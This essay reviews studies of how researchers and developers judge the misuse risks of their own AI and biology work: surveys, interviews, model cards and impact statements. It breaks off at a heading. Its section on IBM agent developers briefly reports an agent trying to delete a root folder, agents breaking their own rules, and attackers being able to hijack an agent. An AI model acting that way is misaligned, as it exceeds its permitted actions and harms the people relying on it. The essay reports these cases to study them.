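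Biosafety levels are a good guide to what could escape from a lab, but not to what others could do with its results. Greene and colleagues point out that computer models of viruses and research on gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population, may be open to misuse. Neither requires work with a dangerous pathogen. The researchers suspect that some participants underestimated the risk of misuse, since most considered the release of information less than once a year and had no training in it.

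Outside reviewers, however, have judged very few biology papers dangerous. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, reports that the American Society for Microbiology sent 3 of 16,000 manuscripts (about 1 in 5,300) for extra security review. Nature Publishing Group saw a potential for misuse in 28 of 74,000 biology submissions (about 1 in 2,600) between 2005 and 2008, and rejected none of them for it. If the 127 life scientists had each submitted a paper, reviewers flagging papers at either rate would most likely have flagged none of them.

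Rappert doubts that such counts show how much dangerous research there is. Reviewers mostly assess one experiment at a time, and the official frameworks did not explain how to weigh possible benefits against possible harms. After 2001, the United States spent billions of dollars more on biodefence, which includes much of the research most likely to cause concern, yet reviewers still flagged few studies. Some counts may also depend on scientists' opinions of their own work. Under a framework that an American advisory board proposed in 2007, the lead scientist decides whether a project is worrying enough for the institution to review. If lead scientists consider their projects harmless, the institution will review few of them, and the low count will seem to confirm the scientists' judgment.

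Scientists' awareness of misuse also varies with their type of research. For *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, Oeschger and Jenal (2018) held discussions with 46 scientists in Switzerland. Those who worked with harmful infectious agents, and some in synthetic biology (the design of new biological parts and organisms), already considered misuse when planning their research. Outside these fields, participants thought awareness was low among their peers, students, managers and even biosafety officers. According to *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, research in countries as different as the United Kingdom, Argentina and Uganda has also found little awareness of misuse threats among life scientists.

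Most of the Swiss participants thought the misuse of biological material was very unlikely compared with other criminal or terrorist threats. They could think of only one large case related to research, the anthrax letters of 2001, and argued that terrorists could more easily get pathogens from nature or from medical facilities. The argument is reasonable, and most of those who made it still wanted to discuss the risk further.

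If scientists who work with dangerous viruses worry and the others don't, both groups may be judging their own work correctly. But a project that nobody associates with weapons can also produce something dangerous. Rappert describes how Australian researchers inserted a gene into the mousepox virus because they wanted a contraceptive for rodents. The altered virus killed many mice, including immunised ones, and the published method raised fears that someone could make smallpox deadlier in the same way.

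AI researchers' views of misuse also seem to vary by field. In Kaffee and colleagues' survey, people who worked on text generation rated their tasks' vulnerability to misuse at 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.3 for machine translation and 2.8 for information extraction. Some of these averages may come from as few as three answers. AI has no general equivalent of biosafety levels to check the ratings against, so text generation may be more open to misuse, or its researchers may just be more alert to it.

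### "Not Me, But Them"

In *LLMs as Research Tools* (2024), under the heading "Not Me, But Them", Liao, Antoniak and colleagues write that researchers who use large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, seem to trust themselves to use the models for limited, low-risk tasks but worry about more extensive or inappropriate use by others. Between November 2023 and April 2024, they emailed 107,346 authors of scientific papers and obtained 816 usable responses (0.8%). About 40% of those who named their field were computer scientists.

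The survey by Liao and colleagues contains little evidence that respondents thought their own use of language models was better than other people's. Liao and colleagues illustrate the idea with one written comment, from a respondent who was "afraid other people will use models to write papers" but reported using them only for editing. Respondents rated the risks, benefits and acceptability of six kinds of use, but did not rate their own use and other people's separately. Many wrote that language models could damage research, for example by flooding journals with shallow papers, but this does not show that they thought their own use was better.

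The ratings only partly support the idea that people keep to low-risk tasks. Respondents rated editing as the least risky use (2.5 out of 5), and 45% used a model for it at least occasionally. However, 49% used one to look for information, which they rated 3.2 or higher for risk.

People could also trust their own use more than other people's without being biased in their own favour. Respondents tended to use a model less often for tasks they considered riskier (a correlation of −0.40). For example, one researcher might think that editing is safe and data analysis is risky, while a colleague thinks the opposite. Each uses a model only for the task they consider safe, and worries about the other's use. At least one of them is wrong about the risks, but neither applies a lower standard to themselves.

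The same could happen when AI researchers choose their projects. In Kaffee and colleagues' survey, 22.7% said they tried to prevent misuse by choosing tasks less prone to it. If many researchers do this, most will consider their own project safer than average simply because they would otherwise have chosen another. Liao and colleagues' survey is otherwise a poor guide to AI development, because it covers people who use language models as research tools, and the harms they had in mind were mostly bad scholarship, such as plagiarism and invented data.

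In a study of eye tracking, which records where people look, Hindennach, Elfares and colleagues (*REFLECTing SPERET*, 2025) had 20 researchers write about their own projects at workshops on privacy and ethics. One foresaw systems that would monitor people's interests and guide their attention, but saw no other use for the results of their own project, which was "not a ground-breaking project". Others set their work apart because it was basic research. One of them, asked about the misuse of a "system", replied that there was no system. AI theorists could make the same defence, and it will often be correct, but research can be useful for building weapons even when that is not its aim, as with the mousepox work.

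### A survey that could settle the question

To find out whether AI researchers underestimate the risks of their own work, a survey should start with a random sample of projects, for example from recent conference papers. One member of each team would use the same scale to rate the risks of their own project, a typical project in their subfield, and a typical project in each of several other subfields. Outsiders would rate every project in the sample, including those whose teams did not reply, to show whether those teams had unusually risky projects.

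Questions should name a specific harm and a period, such as the chance that someone will use the project's results for fraud within five years, because people favor themselves more when a question is vague. The survey should define "typical" as the median. It should also ask researchers to rate the risks of the project separately from those of its downstream use, and to say whether they chose the project because it seemed safe.

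The order of the questions may matter too. Kaffee and colleagues asked people to list problematic uses of each task alongside its vulnerability rating, which could have made the tasks seem more dangerous. Hindennach and colleagues also found that researchers could name possible harms when prompted. A survey could test this by asking half of the teams for examples first and the other half for ratings first.

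The outsiders should include researchers from other subfields and specialists in misuse. They would read the same description of each project without seeing the team's rating. Their ratings are essential because the same gap between "my project" and "a typical project" can have two causes. These invented results, on a scale from 1 (safe) to 5 (dangerous), illustrate the problem:

| Teams' average for their own project | Teams' average for a typical project | Outsiders' average for the same projects | Likely interpretation |
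|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | Researchers overestimate the risks of other people's work |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | Researchers underestimate the risks of their own work |

In both cases, the researchers rate their own projects one point safer than their colleagues'. Without the third column, a critic would probably accuse them of complacency, even if they were right about their own work and too suspicious of everyone else's. The organisers should also check whether different kinds of outsiders agree.

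No one appears to have published such a survey. Kaffee and colleagues came closest. Their 48 respondents used the same five-point scale to rate how vulnerable their own tasks and the whole field of natural language processing were to misuse, and most thought the field was vulnerable. But the paper reports the two sets of ratings separately, without calculating the difference for each person, and no outsiders rated the tasks. Even a large difference would be hard to interpret. A few dangerous tasks are enough to make a whole field vulnerable, so someone could accurately give the field a 5 and their own task a 2.

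Other surveys contain parts of the design. Hindennach and colleagues developed statements about one's own research that AI surveys could borrow, such as "there is a real risk that my research could be misused in harmful ways". They did not ask respondents to compare themselves with colleagues. Their scoring also needs a correction, because respondents get a higher score for ethical reflection if they trust companies and policymakers to deal with ethical issues later, which sounds more like a reason not to reflect.

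Loakman and Lin asked practitioners and outsiders the same questions, but about AI in general. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 types of risk, not individual projects. In a survey by Grace and colleagues, 671 AI researchers answered questions about how concerned other people are, not how risky those people's work is.

The missing survey would not have to be especially large. If the differences between teams' and outsiders' ratings had a standard deviation of one point, about 90 projects would usually be enough to detect an average difference of 0.3 points. Doing this separately for five subfields would take 450 projects. If teams replied at the same low rate as in the UCL survey, the organisers would have to send about 10,500 invitations, roughly a tenth as many as UCL sent.

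## Interviews with researchers and developers about their own projects

Someone who rates the risk of their own project at 2 out of 5 may have examined it carefully or may never have thought about it. Interviewers can find out which, and several teams have interviewed AI researchers and developers about this.

Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities for *That's important, but…*. Half were professors, and the rest were doctoral students or postdocs. Nine worked mainly in AI or related areas. All did applied research that had led, or could lead, to systems for the general public. The interviews were about technology's unintended consequences for society, including those its makers could have foreseen.

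All 20 interviewees said it was important for researchers to consider unintended consequences, but none did so proactively. Yet 18 could recall unintended consequences of their own work. Ten said they spent too little time thinking about such consequences, and four said they spent none.

One participant searched similar papers for problems other teams had reported, and another had a supervisor who turned down an idea because it could have harmful uses. But nobody had a routine for anticipating unintended consequences. Participants mostly thought about them when a funder or conference required an impact statement, a colleague happened to raise a doubt, or something had already gone wrong.

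The interviewees usually took problems seriously once they had happened. Thirteen of the 18 described how the experience had affected later decisions, and three had given up a project or an idea. One changed research topics after reading Reddit comments about a video of the work. Another had released a prototype alongside a paper and expected few people to try it. People submitted more than a million inputs that exposed its weaknesses, and the researcher spent nights fixing the system and answering critics on Twitter.

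### Four ways of deflecting responsibility

Do and colleagues conclude that many participants deflected responsibility for unintended consequences without meaning to. They identify four ways of doing so.

Some participants relied on other people to consider the broader impacts of their research. Participants expressed this attitude most plainly when describing colleagues. One said that some colleagues might think "scientists are not responsible for broader impacts" and leave those to policymakers. No participant fully endorsed that view, though some felt they were not responsible for how other people used their research. Doctoral students also relied on their supervisors, who they assumed would already have spotted any likely problems. Meanwhile, several participants, two of them senior professors, thought students were well prepared because most now take ethics courses, so a supervisor and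 a student can each believe that the other has dealt with the problems.

Others relied on their institutional review board (IRB), the committee that checks research on human participants at American universities. "The whole point of the IRB is that we're doing things ethically, right?" one asked. But as Do and colleagues point out, federal rules bar these boards from considering a study's wider effects on society, and many AI projects never reach a board because they have no human participants. Some of the other participants knew about these limits.

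Several participants thought their good intentions made harm unlikely. A professor of natural language processing, whose research was meant to reduce an existing problem, said "it doesn't make sense for me to worry about the negative consequences". The same professor said that some machine-learning researchers just want to work on algorithms and not worry about social issues. This is one of the clearest examples in these interviews of someone criticising a habit in others but making an exception for their own work. The division of moral labour can't explain this exception, because it would excuse the machine-learning researchers too.

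The professor's argument has some merit, because research that aims to reduce a harm may well be safer on average than research that doesn't. But the professor had once issued a public disclaimer after a project had unintended consequences, so good intentions had not always prevented them. Another participant, who said that "researchers like us" don't try to create harmful things, had discovered unintended consequences only after publication and wanted a way to add a warning to the paper.

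Finally, many participants doubted that their work would have enough impact to do harm. One who worked on language models said that people who wanted to spread fake news on a large scale "probably wouldn't even have used our model". This is often correct, since most research prototypes have few users, and a criminal with access to a better tool gains nothing from a worse one. However, the researcher whose prototype attracted a million hostile inputs had also assumed that it would have little reach. None of the participants could say when their research would become important enough to need checking. These doubts surprised Do and colleagues because they had deliberately chosen people who did applied work, and all of them had also worked in or with industry.

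One participant's story fits none of the four. This researcher had worked on a computer-vision project that made it "easier for the NSA to spy on people" (the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service) and had come to terms with it because "that is kind of why they were funding us". The funder apparently wanted the surveillance, so it was hardly an unintended consequence, and the researcher did not call it harmless.

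Participants also gave reasons unrelated to how dangerous their work was. They had no method for predicting consequences, they were under pressure to publish quickly, and junior researchers in particular felt unqualified. One junior professor said, "I still think that's important, but I just think it's really hard." These reasons make the others harder to interpret, because a researcher with no time to look for problems may find it more comfortable to say there are none. An interviewer who hears "my work is too small to matter" cannot easily tell whether the researcher believed this before neglecting to look for problems or only afterward.

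### Reasons given at companies before 2025

Developers at companies have given some of the same reasons, as well as others that depend on having customers or suppliers. Interviews from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest because most of the systems they covered only made predictions or suggestions for a person to act on.

One common reason developers gave for seeing little risk in their own projects was that the system could not physically hurt anyone. For *Implementing Ethics in AI* (2019), Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson interviewed eight people in Finland who worked on three healthcare projects: a statistical tool for detecting social marginalisation, a speech-recognition tool for diagnostics and an indoor navigation tool. The developers considered only physical harm relevant and felt that none of their systems could cause it. An analyst on the marginalisation tool said that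 "no one is going to die because of it".

But the analyst had just said that the tool could also affect how a region distributes its funds and lead a school to take useless action. So the analyst had noticed these harms and thought them minor compared with death. For a tool meant to find people who need help, sending the help to the wrong place is a serious failure. The diagnostic tool could affect whether people are diagnosed with a memory illness, but its developers thought it was enough that the tool did not make the formal diagnosis itself.

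*Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with six people at five companies, ranging from small software firms to a multinational vehicle company. All six said that taking ethics into account was useful to their organisation, but that their development practices did not do so. Some thought their system could do no direct harm, for example because it was a purely digital tool for business analysis. Vakkuri and colleagues conclude that developers think mainly of physical harm and ignore social and emotional effects.

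That conclusion is fair, but five of the six developers were still concerned about harm from their own systems, and most could name something their organisation did about it. The developer at the vehicle company accepted a small chance of harm and aimed for a system that would cause less harm than people would in the same situation.

The word "ethics" may also have made the interviewees seem less concerned than they were. One avoided it at work because everyone understands it differently and can decide that it isn't relevant. The developer of a medical system felt directly responsible for the well-being of some users, but said that the debate about AI ethics did not really affect most companies, "excluding maybe Google and some others", whose AI was more advanced. If the interviewers had asked only about ethics, they would have missed this sense of responsibility, and the developer would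 have seemed to see danger only in other people's systems.

### Placing the danger in another industry

Developers can also make their own product look safe by comparing it with something more notorious. For *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, Winecoff and Watkins (2022) interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 young AI companies in the United States, mostly about pressure from investors, customers and regulators. They also asked whether the companies had discussed the ethical or social implications of their AI.

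One health entrepreneur said the company had not discussed risks much. The entrepreneur said the product was unlike the AI models that try to predict crime and turn out to be biased against Black people, and that in a regulated industry "we can't get away with that kind of stuff". Another entrepreneur saw less need for such discussions because the company "isn't approving loans for people". A third, whose app might work less well for speakers of some dialects, said dissatisfied users could download another app, whereas an AI that misread X-rays for cancer could put someone through needless chemotherapy.

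One entrepreneur therefore sees health as the safe industry, and another sees it as the dangerous one. Both could be right, because medicine has higher stakes and more scrutiny. But none of these three entrepreneurs compared their product with a typical one in their own field, and almost any product looks harmless next to one of the most criticised uses of AI. These are also single remarks from pages of supporting quotations in Winecoff and Watkins's paper, and they do not show that start-ups in general reason this way. At least three of the entrepreneurs interviewed had designed their AI to work equally well for different demographic groups. Another had trained his models on varied data so that they would work for more people, and found that this made them look less accurate than those of competitors who used easier data.

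The details don't always support these comparisons. The entrepreneur whose company did not approve loans said that the product grouped people by where they live, not by race. In much of the United States, an address is a fairly good clue to race. The health entrepreneur's argument depends on regulators examining the product, so it would not apply to a company that avoided review. Winecoff and Watkins found that most entrepreneurs who discussed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices, considered its process a heavy burden. Some tried to avoid it by working in legal grey areas or exploiting loopholes. It is not clear from the interviews whether this entrepreneur was among them.

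Even when a review takes place, it can discourage developers from thinking about harms for themselves. The medical developer whom Vakkuri and colleagues interviewed said that strict regulations covered these matters so well that the company thought about them "even less". This may be sensible if the regulations cover all the important harms. But the university researchers who relied on an IRB made the same argument, although the IRB did not cover social harms at all.

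### Leaving responsibility to users, suppliers or the public

Some developers accept that their system could do harm but think somebody else should prevent it. The six people in the five-company study took steps to avoid harm, but ultimately left the main responsibility to users. A doctor, for example, would have to make an informed decision about whatever the system suggested. Vakkuri and colleagues see a contradiction in this, because the developers also thought users lacked the technical knowledge to benefit from seeing how the system worked.

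The contradiction is only partial. Doctors routinely judge laboratory results without knowing how the machine works, because they can examine the patient or order another test. Leaving the decision to users is reasonable if they can also check the system's output independently, but much less so if they can't.

Responsibility can also be unclear when a product has several suppliers. Most AI products combine models, data and software from several organisations, and Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, found about 9,700 organisations connected in this way in public documents from November 2022 to October 2026. They cite Widder and Nafus (2023) on the accountability problem this creates. The model's supplier can say that it does not control the product, while the product's seller can say that it did not build the model. In two of the three Finnish healthcare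 projects, developers used other companies' components without knowing in any depth how they worked. This limited what the developers could check, although they had chosen the components themselves.

Open-source software, which anyone may use and modify, may have no customer to hold responsible. In a 2022 study cited by Do and colleagues, Widder and colleagues interviewed contributors to open-source software for deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of people). The contributors felt that the principles of open source left them unable to control how others used it. They were right about its use after release, but a project's members can still decide whether to release the software and which features to add next.

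Two of the entrepreneurs whom Winecoff and Watkins interviewed treated harmful uses as inevitable. One said the company's technology would be great for surveillance in China. This entrepreneur did not want to work there, but added, "Eventually it'll be out there." The other, a self-described futurist who did not "believe in ethics really", said that anything possible will be made. Inevitability is a weaker excuse than it seems, because delaying a technology can give others time to prepare for it, even if somebody would have built it later.

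All of these people could carry on without believing that their technology was benign, and the entrepreneur worried about Chinese surveillance clearly did not believe it was. Someone who thinks a product is harmless may make the same decisions as someone who thinks it is dangerous but unstoppable, so an observer who sees only those decisions could easily mistake one view for the other.

### Developers of AI agents in 2026

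The best current evidence comes from *The Perils of Agency*, for which Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM. All of them worked on AI agents, systems that decide on a series of steps towards a goal and carry them out with tools such as databases and other software. The most common uses were customer support, information technology and internal corporate services.

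The developers named many risks in their own products:

| Risk | Developers who raised it (out of 35) |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate models | 19 |
| Actions that nobody can explain or trace | 16 |
| Leaks of personal information or intellectual property | 14 |
| Attacks on, or damage to, connected tools and data | 10 |
| Agents breaking their own rules | 8 |
| Behaviour that developers cannot reproduce | 8 |
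| Unclear responsibility for what an agent does | 8 |
| Errors that build up over several steps | 7 |
| Delays that build up over several steps | 4 |
| Unauthorised use | 3 |

Some of these risks had already materialised. IBM's cybersecurity team flagged one agent for trying to find and delete a root folder, which contains all the others. In testing, its developer also found that an attacker could take over the agent and use it to take over the entire system it ran on. Another developer said the rules meant to restrain an agent were "not really constraints", because the agent could break them.

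People who describe their products in this way still think the products can cause harm, but most of the harm they described would affect users, clients or the product itself. Lee and colleagues conclude that developers put such risks ahead of wider effects on society, such as job losses and the erosion of privacy.

Lee and colleagues reached this conclusion partly through a ranking exercise. Before the interview, each developer chose the three most concerning principles for their product from a list of eight, which included fairness, accountability, and privacy and security, and rated the relevance of several risks associated with those three. The developer then ranked five randomly selected relevant risks by importance and explained the order.

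The developers' explanations were mostly about whether the product would succeed. Of the 35 developers, 14 considered how well the agent would do its task, 13 whether people would want to use it, 12 how serious a failure would be once the agent was in use, and 11 whether it would break regulations. Nine mentioned business priorities or what clients cared about. Developers had to weigh other risks against more immediate demands. Twenty-two said that safeguards meant more engineering work, 12 that safeguards could make the agent perform worse, and nine that there was too little time.

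This helps explain why product failures came first. Developers soon hear about it when their agent gives a client wrong answers, but they may never know if someone at the client's company loses their job because of the agent. An agent that answers customers' questions is more or less meant to do work that people used to do, so job losses could be a sign of success.

### What the IBM rankings do and do not show

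The rankings are weaker evidence about jobs and privacy than the overall conclusion suggests. Only the handful of developers who had chosen the principle of human, social and environmental well-being could be asked to rank job losses. One of them apparently ranked job losses fourth out of five. As with the UCL question about researchers' greatest worry, people may still be concerned about something they did not choose.

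About half of the developers chose privacy and security as one of their three principles. Lee and colleagues list the five risks that each developer ranked, apparently from most to least important, and at least 11 developers put a leak of confidential information first. One explained that clients always worry about sharing personal information such as ID numbers with external tools. Developers therefore seem to take privacy very seriously when a leak would upset a client. They said less about the more general problem that agents may need access to a lot of personal data to be useful.

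Lee and colleagues contrast the developers with about 10,000 members of the public in ten countries, who were thinking about AI in general and named jobs and privacy among their top concerns. But the developers were thinking about their own products, and might well have given the same answers if asked about AI in general.

Fifteen developers also described risks as another team's responsibility or outside their own role. One said, "I'm the tech guy", and considered regulation somebody else's concern. Another's agent depended on a tool with a security flaw that the tool's owners did not consider a priority. The developer who said that an agent's constraints were not really constraints also called the agent "just a tool for the office worker" and thought the worker was to blame if the agent did not work well. That view is hard to defend when the developer already knows that the agent can ignore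 its instructions. Others disagreed with blaming the worker, and one said that a company should not fire an employee for an agent's mistake.

Lee and colleagues found that poorly understood solutions led developers to rank a risk higher. One developer put leaks of confidential data near the top because they could happen in many unpredictable ways and nobody fully understood how to stop them. If these developers had been looking for reasons to feel comfortable, they would probably have given such risks low priority.

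Seventeen developers worried that their safeguards were inconsistent, partly because many relied on one AI model to check another, and one described a disclaimer to users as "just giving up". The more reliable safeguards often worked by making the agent less capable, for example by having it follow a fixed sequence of steps or ask a person for approval. Developers then had to weigh safety against the features that made the product worth buying. Developers in that position have a financial reason to accept a risk even when they judge it accurately.

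Fourteen developers gave a risk lower priority when they trusted the model, tools or design of their agent. One, whose confidence came partly from using larger models, said that the team's agents "don't hallucinate anymore", meaning that they no longer made things up. MacKenzie's certainty trough would predict that developers trust a model too much when they use it without having made it. But developers can test a model they did not train, and Lee and colleagues did not check whose confidence was justified.

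### How much weight the interviews can bear

Interviews are good at discovering people's reasons but bad at measuring how common those reasons are. If one researcher in ten believes that an IRB will catch any problem, and everyone who believes it mentions it, 20 random interviews have an 88% chance of turning up the belief at least once. Fifteen of the 35 IBM developers, or 43%, placed some risks outside their responsibility. Even if they were a random sample of all such developers at the company, the true share could be anywhere from about 28% to 59%. The other 20 did not necessarily disagree, because some people never get to a subject in a loosely structured conversation.

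The samples were not random. Lee and colleagues recruited only developers who had already dealt with risks in their products, so other IBM developers may be less aware of such risks. Do and colleagues said in their invitation that they wanted to help researchers anticipate unintended consequences, which probably attracted people who cared about the subject. Winecoff and Watkins found six of their 23 entrepreneurs through direct or indirect contacts. All these biases probably make researchers and developers look more concerned than they are.

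Companies can also keep people from talking. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) contacted more than 150 professionals, most of them ethics specialists at technology companies, and interviewed 25. Many others declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from their company's lawyers, and four of those who took part refused to be recorded. The people who know the most alarming things may be the least free to discuss them, although people with nothing to report may also be unwilling to spend an hour on an interview.

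The interviewers may have influenced the answers. It is hard to tell someone who studies unintended consequences that such consequences are unimportant, and Do and colleagues advise taking their finding that participants considered them important "with a grain of salt". Participants' admission that nobody looked for these consequences proactively is more credible because it was embarrassing. To make such admissions easier, the interviewers asked participants about habits in their labs and research communities as well as their personal habits. This may partly explain why the harshest remarks were about colleagues.

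The interviewer at IBM worked for the company's research division at the time. Developers may have been more open with a colleague than with an outsider, since both were bound by the same company's rules. But they may also have been more reluctant to suggest to a colleague that the company's products could damage society than to discuss technical faults, which are an ordinary topic at work. That reluctance would also explain the emphasis on product failures, which Lee and colleagues attribute to business priorities. Interviews by outsiders at several companies could help separate the two explanations.

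Most of the participants Ali and colleagues interviewed were specialists who had to persuade product teams to act on ethical concerns, so their accounts provide a partial check on what developers say about themselves. The specialists found the teams largely agreeable, and one who had worked at several companies recalled that everyone was happy to help. But the specialists still struggled to get their recommendations carried out, especially when these could delay a launch, and they lacked support from senior managers. The university researchers reported a very similar mix of goodwill and inaction in themselves.

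### Accepting responsibility without looking for harm

The 20 computer scientists accepted responsibility in principle even more readily than the researchers in the UCL survey, two thirds of whom agreed that the creators of AI systems should be held responsible for what the systems do. Many of the 20 still deflected responsibility. They thought the principle did not yet apply to them because their work was too small or too well-intentioned, or because somebody else had already checked it. Many of the survey's respondents may have had the same reservations, so the two sets of findings may not conflict.

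The survey statement also concerns what happens after a system is in use, whereas Do and colleagues asked what researchers do beforehand. The researcher with the million hostile inputs had accepted responsibility in the survey's sense by repairing the prototype, answering critics and publishing a disclaimer. The same researcher thought it "extremely difficult to predict what can go wrong" before people use a system in the real world. Similarly, some of the developers Vakkuri and colleagues interviewed planned to apologise for unpredictable behaviour and deal with each case as it arose.

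This approach can work when the damage is small and the developer can still change the system, as when a team takes down a faulty demo or corrects a business forecast. But once thousands of people have copied a piece of software, the team can't take it back, and it may have no way to limit the consequences by the time anyone holds it responsible.

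## Risks named in papers, model documentation and company reports

Many researchers and companies publish accounts of what could go wrong with their work. Several teams have compared these accounts with what happened later, using news reports of harm, patents and the opinions of outside experts. These studies come closest to testing whether people judge the risks of their own work accurately. But the writers may leave out risks they know about, because readers can reject a paper, sue a company or choose another model.

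### How the AI Model Risk Catalog was built

Developers who share an AI model often publish a model card, a short description of what the model does and where it may fail. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) analysed all 461,181 model cards that were on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, in July 2024. They found sections on matters such as limitations, bias and misuse in 64,116 cards. About 85% of these sections had no real content, usually because the developer had never filled in the template. Developers had named risks in only 9,668 cards, or 2.1% of the total. Developers who leave a section empty aren't claiming that their model is harmless, so the catalogue doesn't show what most developers think about risk.

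The team used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to split the text into 37,401 mentions of risk. Some were vague ("makes mistakes") and others very specific ("biases toward anime female characters"). Many developers had copied their risk sections from other cards, and removing duplicates left the 2,863 distinct risks in the catalogue. GPT-4o also sorted the risks into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of 967 risks from earlier research and industry frameworks. It used the same categories to sort 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile from news reports about harm from AI. In a check of 50 developer-reported risks, human coders agreed with 84% of its classifications.

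| Category | Share of risks developers named | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| Model capability and safety failures | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control over decisions | 0.6% | 2% |

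### Misuse in model cards

The first two categories make up about 81% of the risks developers named but only 51% of the recorded harms. Rao and colleagues think capability problems feature so heavily because developers see technical faults first-hand when they build and test the models. The largest gap is in malicious use, which developers seldom mentioned. Most of the recorded cases were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, such as deepfake videos that cheated Canadian immigrants out of thousands of dollars. One text-to-video model's card listed the risk that the model "outputs realistic faces", but not what someone might do with them.

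The 4% for malicious use amounts to about 1,500 mentions, so at most about 15% of the 9,668 cards include it. In the UCL survey, malicious use and misuse were AI researchers' two most common worries about AI in general. People who work on AI therefore seem to think of misuse more readily when they consider AI as a whole than when they describe their own models, as one would expect if they saw the danger in other people's systems. But the survey and the cards cover different groups, and someone allowed to name only one worry will probably choose a more dramatic one than someone filling in a form about limitations. Many of the models on Hugging Face may also be of little use for malicious purposes.

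For developers, the figures hardly support Rao and colleagues' claim that misinformation is also a blind spot (10% against 13%). The academic and industry frameworks fall further short, at 6%. They do better on malicious use (17%) and give far more space than developers to social, economic and environmental harm (18%).

Developers may be catching up in their coverage of misuse. The share of risks in the catalogue that involve misuse quadrupled between October 2022 and July 2024. Rao and colleagues link the increase to the spread of models that handle images as well as text.

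Developers can also name a risk without finding where it arises in their system. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that American healthcare providers used to identify patients who needed extra care. The developers explicitly worried about bias, but they had the model estimate how ill people were from how much their care had cost. Black patients spend far less on care for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. A model card for that system could have listed bias as a risk without giving anyone a reason to look at the cost data.

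### Incident reports as a yardstick

The table's percentages are shares of two different things, the risks developers list and the incidents that occur, so they don't show whether developers exaggerate bias or underestimate fraud. Suppose a developer lists four risks: bias, wrong answers, poor results in Finnish and fraud. Criminals then use the model for 100 scams, and nothing else goes wrong. Fraud makes up 25% of the developer's list and 100% of the incidents, a gap of 75 points, even though the developer foresaw the only harm that occurred.

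The two columns also describe different systems. The incidents include a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray and a Google image search for "CEO" in which the first woman shown was a Barbie doll. Most of the models on Hugging Face are language models, whose developers had no reason to warn about warehouse accidents. The comparison is therefore not a fair test of how developers judge the risks of their own work.

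Rao and colleagues counted duplicates in this comparison, so a warning that one developer wrote and 50 others pasted into their own cards counts 51 times. They defend this by saying that the same risk can also appear in several papers or news reports. But a developer who pastes in a warning may not have thought about it. The paper gives the same 44% and 37% for its catalogue of distinct risks, so it is hard to tell how much the copies affect the results.

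The incident database is also incomplete, because an event enters it only if somebody notices the harm, connects it with AI and tells a journalist, and a contributor then submits the story. A deepfake of a politician easily meets these conditions, but a job applicant rejected by a biased model may never learn that a model was involved. Bias could therefore make up more than 27% of the real harm, in which case developers' emphasis on it would be more accurate than it looks.

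Slow harms, such as growing inequality, are even less likely to appear as incidents. Rao and colleagues accept this, and regard researchers' attention to these harms as forward-looking rather than mistaken. They also acknowledge that media coverage may distort the database. A warning can also look exaggerated because it worked. If a developer writes that nobody should use a model for urgent medical decisions, and hospitals follow the advice, there is no incident to record.

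An investigator could make better use of the same material by starting from the incidents. For each one, they would identify the model, find the model card its developer had published before the incident and check whether it mentioned that kind of harm. The catalogue would help because it links risks to particular models, but news reports don't always name the model, and many companies keep their risk assessments private. For now, the low figure for misuse is good evidence of what developers leave out of model cards, but much weaker evidence of what they believe.

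### Impact statements at NeurIPS

In 2020, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading machine-learning conference, required authors to include a statement of each paper's broader impact and told them to "take care to discuss both positive and negative outcomes". The statement did not count towards the page limit. If a paper was very theoretical, its authors could write that the statement was not applicable.

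For *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, and about 10% of authors effectively opted out. The rate was 25% for theory papers and 2% for papers on applications, so authors seem to have opted out mainly where harm was hardest to foresee. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in the paper on GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. OpenAI had a good deal of money at stake in the model, so a commercial interest does not always stop researchers from discussing risks.

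Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms to compare positive and negative content. Words like "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement on average and words like "negative" 3.6 times. Words for strengths were about twice as common as words for limitations. The measure is crude, as the team acknowledges, because a writer can say that a method could help hospitals, and so describe a benefit, without using any synonym for "positive".

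For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos read 300 of the statements closely. Efficiency was the most common theme (30%), followed by bias (24%), robustness and reliability (21%) and privacy (19%). Only 6% of statements dealt with effects on work and jobs. Some authors discussed only benefits, and a few ruled out harm, including one team that wrote that "no one is put at disadvantage from this research". Others described benefits at length and ended with a brief warning, for example that any method like theirs "runs the risk of being applied to military activities". Nanayakkara and colleagues did not count how many authors left out harms.

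*Adversarial for Good?* (2021) covers a field in which researchers invent attacks that trick AI systems into making mistakes. It finds that 45 of the 88 papers with an impact statement discussed negative effects on society. The other 43 did not, even though the conference had asked for this.

Some impact statements argue that a paper adds little risk because the relevant technology or information is already available. A team that reconstructed human bodies in three dimensions from images wrote that its method only improved on existing ones, so it was unlikely to help people misuse technology "which is already available to anyone". Rao and colleagues grant in their statement that criminals could exploit a catalogue of AI failures, but point out that all the information was already public. Each team may well be right about its own contribution, but if 1,000 teams each make surveillance or fraud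 slightly easier, the combined effect may be large.

### Why the statements may not reflect beliefs

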